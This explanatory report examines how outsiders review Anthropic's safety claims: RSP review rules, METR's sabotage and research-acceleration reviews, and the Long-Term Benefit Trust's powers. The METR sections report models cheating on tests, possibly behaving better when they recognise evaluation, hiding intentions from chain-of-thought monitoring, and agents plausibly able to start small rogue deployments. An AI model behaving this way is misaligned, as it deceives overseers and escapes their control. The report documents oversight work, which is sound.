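Version 3.4 requires external review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The CEO, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the LTBT can each determine that the redactions go that far. Since April 2026 the LTBT has also been able to request a review of any report, though thezvi noted that it had not done so for the August one.

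Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must approve its choice. Candidates need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can mislead. Their organisation's income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Neither the organisation nor the people who conduct or supervise the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also may not have family members, partners or housemates at the company. These rules are stricter than any Google wrote down for its ethics council.

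Anthropic must give the reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and trustees, redacting only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It then asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They have to leave out confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The weakness of this process is that the CEO will normally have approved the report and the plans that depend on it before the reviewers comment, so a damning review could embarrass Anthropic without having delayed anything. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviewers finish before the board and trustees start their own review.

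METR reviewed parts of the August report under weaker terms, although no rule required Anthropic to arrange a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any of their text, although it redacted nothing. METR published this review 67 days after the report and a second one 83 days after it, when Anthropic was close to the earliest date for its next report.

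### Staff reports, procedural reviews and changes to the text

Anthropic's employees are its most knowledgeable reviewers. At least 200 receive the full report, and the rest of the regular staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Under the policy in force until July 2026, all regular staff received the full report. Anthropic narrowed access because it was growing and some of the material was very sensitive. That is a fair reason, but Anthropic relies on readers of the full report to object if the public version hides too much, and there are now fewer of them.

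Any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously or by name. In the first version of this system, employees sent reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose work they were most likely to criticise. One commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post about Anthropic's early experience, suggested that an external auditor could review the reporting rules and publish an opinion. Anthropic has since added recipients, including an executive who does not report to the officer and, for complaints about the officer, a member of the board. Its updated rules, published in March 2026, require the company to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and tell the board every quarter about all reports, including those it found baseless. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the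 board promptly and may also tell the public.

About once a year, Anthropic must also commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This is a narrow compliance review, but it would still be valuable because an outsider could establish whether the trustees got their briefings, whether the internal criticism reached the CEO and whether Anthropic investigated the staff reports. But Anthropic does not promise to publish the result. Its log listed no completed review as of late May 2026, and none appears to be public.

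The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees can therefore object to a change but not veto it. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect. It doesn't have to give advance notice, so the public may first learn that a rule has been removed on the day the removal takes effect.

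The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which METR included in its comparison, also explain how each company will update its text.

### Reviewing a company against rules it can rewrite

Anthropic can rewrite its own safety policy, but reviewers can still use the policy to check compliance because the company keeps old versions online and logs every change, usually with a reason. It also posts marked-up comparisons for most small revisions, though its log has none for the major rewrites of 2024 and 2026. A reviewer can check each decision against the version in force that day. Under this method, Anthropic's overdue evaluations in 2024 still count as a breach, regardless of how much time the next deadline allowed.

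The method fails when a company removes a rule before it applies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concluded that the policy ultimately depends on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. In a later post on the August report, he accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones. But he now expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He thinks the point of committing in advance is to bind the company even when it believes the case shouldn't count.

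The history of Anthropic's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research shows why this is hard to judge from outside. In version 3.0, Anthropic described the threshold as fitting two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, and that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough. The difference is large because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, which makes models effectively nine times bigger. At double the pace, models would become effectively 81 times bigger (9 × 9) in a year.

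Version 3.4 narrowed the definition again in July. The threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The company explains that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend might just continue. That aim is reasonable, but steady progress could also hide AI taking over most of the research as gains from other sources ran out.

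The new definition took effect one week before the August report's coverage date. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two in that report, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. When a measurement is this close to the threshold, whoever controls the definition has a lot of influence over the result, though no evidence suggests that Anthropic chose the wording to get this one.

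On November 10 Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold after all, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It disclosed this in a filing for its stock market listing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. What Anthropic had to do next depended heavily on which version of the policy was in force. The nearest equivalent threshold in version 2.2 was a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development, which would have required, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop states from stealing it. Under version 3.4 Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development, and better tests of its models and safeguards, while security against states is now a recommendation for the industry.

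Anthropic has since done more than the policy seems to require. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei announced in late November that the company had raised its safety and security standards for training its next generation of models and had postponed the start from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Supporters can fairly take this as a sign that the company's judgement matters more than the wording of its policy. But a compliance reviewer needs a written rule to compare with the decision, and an outsider cannot tell from Amodei's announcement what would have made Anthropic wait longer.

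The November decision also leaves it unclear whether outside review of the next risk report is compulsory. The rule applies to models that have crossed the threshold. Anthropic now says that the threshold is met because of a trend, but that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not crossed it. In one table of the policy, Anthropic promises external review once AI research reaches this point, but a footnote says that the entry only summarises commitments made elsewhere. In that case, the two conditions would still apply. The next report is due by mid-February 2027. In November, UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that Anthropic was considering another update to the policy.

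## METR's outside reviews of developers' risk claims

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, and became independent in December 2023. Much of its work is measuring what AI models can do, but since 2025 it has also reviewed developers' written arguments that their models pose little risk. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments.

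According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work. The companies give it access to their models and tokens, which are effectively credit for running them. Unlike an ordinary auditor, METR therefore has no fee to lose if it annoys a company, but it can lose access. It also works under non-disclosure agreements, and its terms have changed from project to project.

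| METR's publication | What the company could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4, October 2025 | Read it first, to protect confidential information | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redact or veto | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
| Section on automated research, May 2026 | Redact or veto | Anthropic changed nothing |
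| Frontier Risk Report on four companies, May 2026 | Redact its own information or withdraw, but not veto the report | Some supporting detail came out |
| Acceleration of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information, but not METR's overall conclusions | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the first three reviews, Anthropic wrote the argument about how dangerous a model was, and METR criticised it rather than building its own case. For each main claim, METR judged separately whether Anthropic had shared enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. METR could therefore agree that a risk was low and still find that Anthropic hadn't shown it. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, and reserved "critical" for a flaw likely to affect the conclusion.

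### The pilot sabotage report, October 2025

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic drafted a report on whether Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The report covered nine routes, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself outside the company. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks longer than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

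METR began its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on August 20, when Anthropic shared the draft risk report. METR saw the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic used to decide that Opus 4 was below an important threshold for autonomy. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about an early version of the model.

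METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. Some of them concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this text for signs of bad intentions. But if they also penalise bad intentions there during training, the model may learn to stop writing them down without giving them up. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

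This correction is probably the best argument for METR's method. METR staff later attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside Anthropic, so the company had apparently misunderstood its own training until an outsider asked a specific question.

METR had less success with interviews. It wanted to question employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, and Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee can't vouch for all the answers on a checklist that covers topics from training methods to undisclosed abilities.

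METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory pursue bad goals and recognise tests instinctively, without spelling out either. METR thought this unlikely to matter in a model with such limited abilities.

METR also found the redactions reasonable. They protected commercial secrets or information that others could misuse, and Anthropic marked each one in place, so readers knew nothing else was missing. One redacted figure was an estimate of the growth between models in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The estimate mattered to METR's verdict, but METR could not verify it.

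Over two months of exchanges, significant objections fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine. Some of the remaining objections were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more objections than the net drop of 11.

### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

The next review took three weeks. Anthropic shared its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 with METR on February 11, 2026, received METR's draft criticism on February 25, and sent back a revised report on March 3. METR saw the five passages Anthropic had redacted and another internal critique, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

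METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it raises two main objections. The first is that Opus 4.6 might have noticed when Anthropic was testing it and therefore behaved better. METR had its own reason to doubt the model's good behaviour, having caught it cheating in 19 test runs, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two in the same way. The second objection is that Anthropic had very little evidence of what the model could not do, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

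Some of Anthropic's private answers revealed flaws in its evidence. A scan of its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power had failed on 4% of them, but employees had looked over the unscanned tasks and found nothing worse, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed that an experiment testing whether the model could secretly complete side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

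After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. In one of the significant objections, METR had asked Anthropic to state more clearly what abilities a model would need to commit sabotage, preferably in a testable form.

METR also admitted that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence didn't exist at launch, so anyone reading the same report then would have had less reason to accept its conclusion.

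### The survey behind the May 2026 verdict

Anthropic relied on the same 16 employees in its February 2026 risk report. The section on automated research and development (R&D) covered the risk that AI could do research by itself and so bring about dangerous advances faster than people could manage them. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 because the model couldn't replace even the company's entry-level researchers. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to settle the matter, so it asked the employees whether the model could do so.

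METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on survey questions, summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations, an internal review, and some of the company's monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its surrounding software and tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so respondents who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as those who put it at 49%. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could have reported that no one believed the model met the threshold, even though no reader would have called the risk very low.

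Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Three thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk, so nobody would have found out if any of the other 11 had also misread the question.

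Anthropic had also titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told employees that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached that safety level. In the table containing the main question, Anthropic asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could lead people to understate what the model could do. Its own randomised trials with programmers had also led it to doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work. Even so, in the methodology for a survey of its own that month, METR (2026) described surveys as a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence.

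The argument had two weaknesses that better questions would not have fixed. AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed, without explicitly arguing for it, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right.

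METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. It rated its objections significant rather than critical for the same reason. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's original evidence.

METR published two versions of this review because Anthropic was about to correct the report. One of the five employees had never directly answered the main question, and Anthropic had counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. The original review treats this as a significant issue, but the updated one omits it because METR expected Anthropic to make the missing answer clear. The updated review also omits a complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to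 the model's software.

METR (2026) recommends the original version of its review, which assesses what Anthropic actually sent. METR also published two versions in March and gave the same advice then (METR, 2026). Publishing both is good practice because it shows readers what Anthropic got wrong and makes them less likely to blame the company for errors it has since fixed.

None of this affected a decision about Opus 4.6, which was already in use. METR's review explicitly did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that Anthropic had by the time METR finished checking the argument about Opus 4.6.

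### How fast research was accelerating, November 2026

In its next major study of Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR collected its own evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the evidence it could use, which includes scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, computing budgets, headcounts, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently and gathered data for it. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

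METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was an index combining scores on many tests, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

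Including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic had finished training three of those models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

Employees using the most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If they were right, it is odd that progress had only doubled. They may overestimate how much AI helps them, or other parts of the research may slow progress. METR warned, as it had in May, that such answers are hard to interpret.

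METR also listed reasons why its estimate could be wrong. A German translation, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), includes the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index had sometimes understated changes in real-world impact. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

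Outsiders cannot settle these doubts because Anthropic removed from a report of about 100 pages most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and that its findings depended on it. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, especially since much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

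Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, since a study of a dangerous acceleration shouldn't help other developers accelerate too. But a company would also have a commercial reason to remove the same passages, and readers can't tell the reason for each redaction.

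Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR also checked this public report against the private version and other internal data, and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", NDTV reported. This is a more serious criticism than the one in May, when METR disputed Anthropic's evidence but accepted its conclusion.

### What Anthropic's threshold statement triggers

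According to Zinner, an earlier amendment to Anthropic's prospectus warned that the company "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold for accelerated AI research. METR published its assessment on November 5, and METR's Ajeya Cotra commented that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On November 10, Anthropic filed the amendment in which it agreed that it had met the threshold. Neither Anthropic nor METR has shown that the assessment led to the amendment.

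Anthropic also used the November 10 amendment to offer its shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be careful in that document regardless of what METR thought.

The policy's duties to delay apply only if a particular model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's announcement was about a trend. The day before the announcement, Anthropic said in the technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have crossed the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On that reading, Anthropic has no duty to delay for now, and the announcement triggers only the security research, record-keeping and better testing that it plans for this stage.

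If Anthropic later decides that one of its models has crossed the threshold, that will meet the first condition for both a delay and compulsory outside review of its next risk report. A reviewer would therefore want Anthropic's assessment of every important internal model, including unreleased ones. McCandlish promised on November 5 that the company would soon publish its analysis of where it stood against the policy.

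### The Frontier Risk Report, May 2026

METR's Frontier Risk Report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed how each company used AI agents internally rather than checking one new product. METR designed it to repeat periodically, whether or not anyone had released a model. This addresses the problem that internal systems change without a launch to prompt a review.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the review process. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. It also shared information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what non-public information to disclose, and then wrote the public report.

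METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find and shut it down. It expected agents to become substantially better at this within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

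METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. METR had more editorial freedom than usual, since no company could veto the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response.

Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether any others joined and left besides the four that stayed. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR described some of the removed material as interesting detail that supported its main claims.

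METR openly said that it accepted these terms because it needs good relationships with the companies, and that this need affected the project's design and how hard it resisted particular redactions. One reader commented below the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

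Because the report avoids comparisons, a government could not use it to learn which company most needed attention, and a company with weak safeguards would feel less pressure to catch up with the others. METR still stands by its conclusions, and without these concessions there might have been no report on four competitors.

### The limits of reviewing by invitation

When METR's staff released the first review in October 2025, they acknowledged its biggest weakness, which was that they had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith. They wrote that their practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

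The correction about training pressure illustrates the problem. METR asked a good question, but it relied on Anthropic to search its own records and report a result unfavorable to the company. A dishonest company could have repeated its first answer, and METR would have had only one employee interview to check it against. By November 2026 METR had far more data and about 15 interviews, but Anthropic still supplied the data and excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews.

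Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting a reviewer that kept finding fault with its evidence. METR doesn't seem to have set out to find alarming results. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and most of those who worked on the November study changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence. But a developer that expected a worse review could choose not to ask for one, and METR cannot require one.

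METR also has few people and limited expertise. In May it reviewed one section of a risk report and did not examine the two on chemical and biological weapons. It said it lacked the expertise to investigate whether AI research was a good early warning for automation in those fields or in cybersecurity. Its 11-week study of acceleration covered only one company, so METR could not say whether OpenAI or Google had sped up as much.

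In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies and suggested METR as a suitable one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. Evaluators inside a company could check more of its answers themselves, but they would depend even more on its goodwill unless someone outside the company guaranteed their position.

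Even then, a company could keep what the reviewers found from the public. thezvi endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see METR's full report. Congress could then question the company about the evidence without publishing details that might help its rivals. METR cannot give legislators the unredacted report on its own authority, because it agreed to let Anthropic decide which non-public information to release.

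## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as a standing reviewer

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can review the company without being invited, whereas METR can do so only at Anthropic's invitation. The trustees have a contractual right to ask for information, and they must approve the outsiders whom Anthropic's policy requires to review risk reports. They can also elect and remove a majority of the board, while none of the bodies that DeepMind, Google and Meta set up could replace any directors.

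### A trust that serves a purpose

In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Delaware also allows purpose trusts, whose trustees pursue a goal and have no such beneficiaries. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes a purpose trust that the three drafted as outside counsel to Anthropic. Its trustees must use their powers to make sure that the company combines profit with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its mission, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

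In announcing the trust in 2023, Anthropic justified it with an argument about externalities, which are the effects of a deal on people who had no part in it. The general public can't bargain with a company the way customers and workers can. In an ordinary corporation, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. A public benefit corporation (PBC) lets its directors give weight to other people's interests, but doesn't give those people any power over the directors. Anthropic therefore created a new kind of stockholder that has votes but no financial interest. It expected the trust to intervene only in decisions with consequences far beyond the company, not in everyday business.

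The trust has five seats. Trustees own no Anthropic shares, take none of its profits and are paid only for their time, as Anthropic explained when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, and only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains. The other trustees as of October 21, 2026 were Bernanke, Richard Fontaine, who heads the think tank Center for a New American Security, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that the fifth seat had been empty since August.

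### Who elects the board

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its share-offering prospectus on June 1, 2026 and a public version on October 26, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), provides for five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, and generally has no other vote | None |
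| F | Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

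After the offering, the trust will elect four of the board's seven directors, and Class F and Class A stockholders will elect the other three, according to a Reuters report on the filing, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Two of those three are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair. Anthropic had not yet named the third.

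The founders can fill all three of these seats on their own because their single Class F share has more votes than all Class A shares combined. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote that share, so any four who agree can choose the three directors.

A claim that the seventh director also needs the consent of the board's nominating committee remains unconfirmed. Neither the cover of the prospectus nor Reuters's account of the seats mentions such a condition. If the condition exists, its effect would depend on the committee's members, who include Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally expects that committee to be independent, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over the board, KSL reported. Anthropic created the trust to make its board more independent of stockholders, but the trust's power also lets Anthropic drop an ordinary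 safeguard against management choosing its own overseers.

The founders' extra votes can lapse. A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, and Class F begins to expire when no more than two founders or their successors remain. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a traditional defence against hostile takeovers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and the trust to run it after that.

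### What the trustees can review

Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse on certain grounds, such as protecting its customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. The trustees also get advance notice of some board actions that could materially affect the business. This puts them in a much stronger position than METR, which depended on Anthropic's willingness to investigate and answer honestly when it asked how the company had trained Claude Opus 4. A trustee with the same question would have a contractual right to request the information. But most of the trustees have demanding jobs elsewhere, so their right to request resources may matter as much as their right to information, if they use it to get expert help.

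Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), gives the trustees a more specific role. The company must brief them regularly and send them each risk report, together with the chief executive's decision and the internal criticism of the draft. Since April 2026 they have been able to request an external review of any risk report. When the policy requires external review, Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. They can only advise the board on changes to the policy.

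The trustees do not appear to have used their power to request a review, either for the August 2026 report or since. Outsiders cannot judge the briefings, because neither the trust nor Anthropic publishes what the trustees ask or are told.

There could be good reasons for this. The trustees may have questioned Anthropic privately and been satisfied, or seen no point in requesting a review when METR was already working on one. But the trust was also short of members. In January 2026 two of the founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, finished their terms, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined (Anthropic, 2026). The trust then seems to have had only three of its five seats filled until Bernanke joined in July. When Anthropic published its risk report on August 14, he had been a trustee for six weeks at most. Cuéllar left that month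 to take a job at Anthropic, which reduced the trust to three members again until October.

The biggest change to Anthropic's governance in 2026, the February rewrite of the RSP, also came during this shortage. In 2023, Anthropic had given as one example of the trust's purpose making sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to protect models from theft by nation states instead of putting speed to market first. The rewrite changed that level of security from a requirement that Anthropic's own models might trigger into a recommendation for the whole industry. The trustees' advice on the rewrite does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot use the episode to judge how well the trustees review Anthropic. They may have argued against the rewrite and lost, or they may have found the company's reasons convincing.

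### A disputed decision, worked through

Imagine that in March 2027 Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve a new model for large-scale autonomous research inside the company. Several employees object that the monitoring would miss a model that sabotaged experiments slowly. The two executives read the objection, decide the risk is acceptable and let the model start work.

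The trustees would receive the risk assessment, the decision and the objection, though possibly after the model had started working. They could ask for the monitoring records, and Anthropic would have to provide them unless one of its grounds for refusal applied. They could also request an external review of the next risk report. The policy gives reviewers 30 days to comment, and the model could keep working during that time. Anthropic would need the trustees' approval for the report only if its case for going ahead relied heavily on the argument that rivals would create much the same danger anyway.

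If the trustees were still worried, they could not order Anthropic to switch the model off. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the prospectus gives them no power to dismiss Dario Amodei either. The board can do both with four of its seven votes. The trustees would most obviously approach the four directors they elect, two of whom, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026. But those directors decide for themselves. If they sided with Amodei, the trustees could remove them and elect others, but that would be a drastic response to one model, and probably a slow one, because good candidates take time to find.

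The trust also needs all four of its board seats filled to hold a majority of the sitting directors. In the prospectus, Anthropic promises it a majority of the authorised seats, which may not be the same thing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October, leaving three directors from the trust and three others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei would have decided if the six had split evenly over whether to overrule him.

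Stockholders might sue if the board stopped a lucrative project, but they would probably struggle to win. Delaware law protects a PBC director who balances profit against the public benefit, as long as the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that every sensible person would reject. On July 29, 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed a stockholder suit over a deal in which two lenders took control of another PBC, MPower Financing, because the plaintiffs had not overcome this protection, according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026). The court also held that PBC directors have no duty to get the highest price when they sell a company. But the same protection would cover directors who let the disputed model keep working, so the law allows the board to act on the trustees' concerns but does not require it to.

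Pressure from inside the company could be harder to resist than a lawsuit. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, after protests from Microsoft, other investors and employees who held valuable shares. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. That assurance is less reassuring for people who want the trust to restrain management, because its directors might one day need to remove a chief executive and uphold that decision under pressure.

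### Whether stockholders can undo the trust

Critics have long complained that the trust's rules aren't public. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Anthropic had published few details, that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. loops wrote that the trust agreement still wasn't public in early October 2026 and that the trust didn't have to make public filings.

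The prospectus partly answers this objection, because Anthropic now has to explain who elects which directors in a document that investors can sue over if it is misleading. But the cover states that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, and a critic would want to know the exceptions.

The critics were right that stockholders could overrule the trustees. Under the original rules, as Morley and colleagues describe them, the trustees could make important changes to the trust with the stockholders' agreement. They could also do so with the directors' agreement, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could make such changes without the trustees' consent. Counsel wrote that the charter and the trust agreement used the same amendment rules, but loops found no way in the October charter for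 other stockholders to override the trust, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement.

Anthropic defended this "failsafe" by saying that the trust was an experiment and that people rarely get something so new right the first time. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power, because by then Anthropic would have more experience and more would be at stake. This defence is reasonable, because five people who choose their own successors could turn out to be foolish or captured, and without an override nobody could correct them. But the failsafe is hard to assess without knowing how large the supermajority is and who could assemble it.

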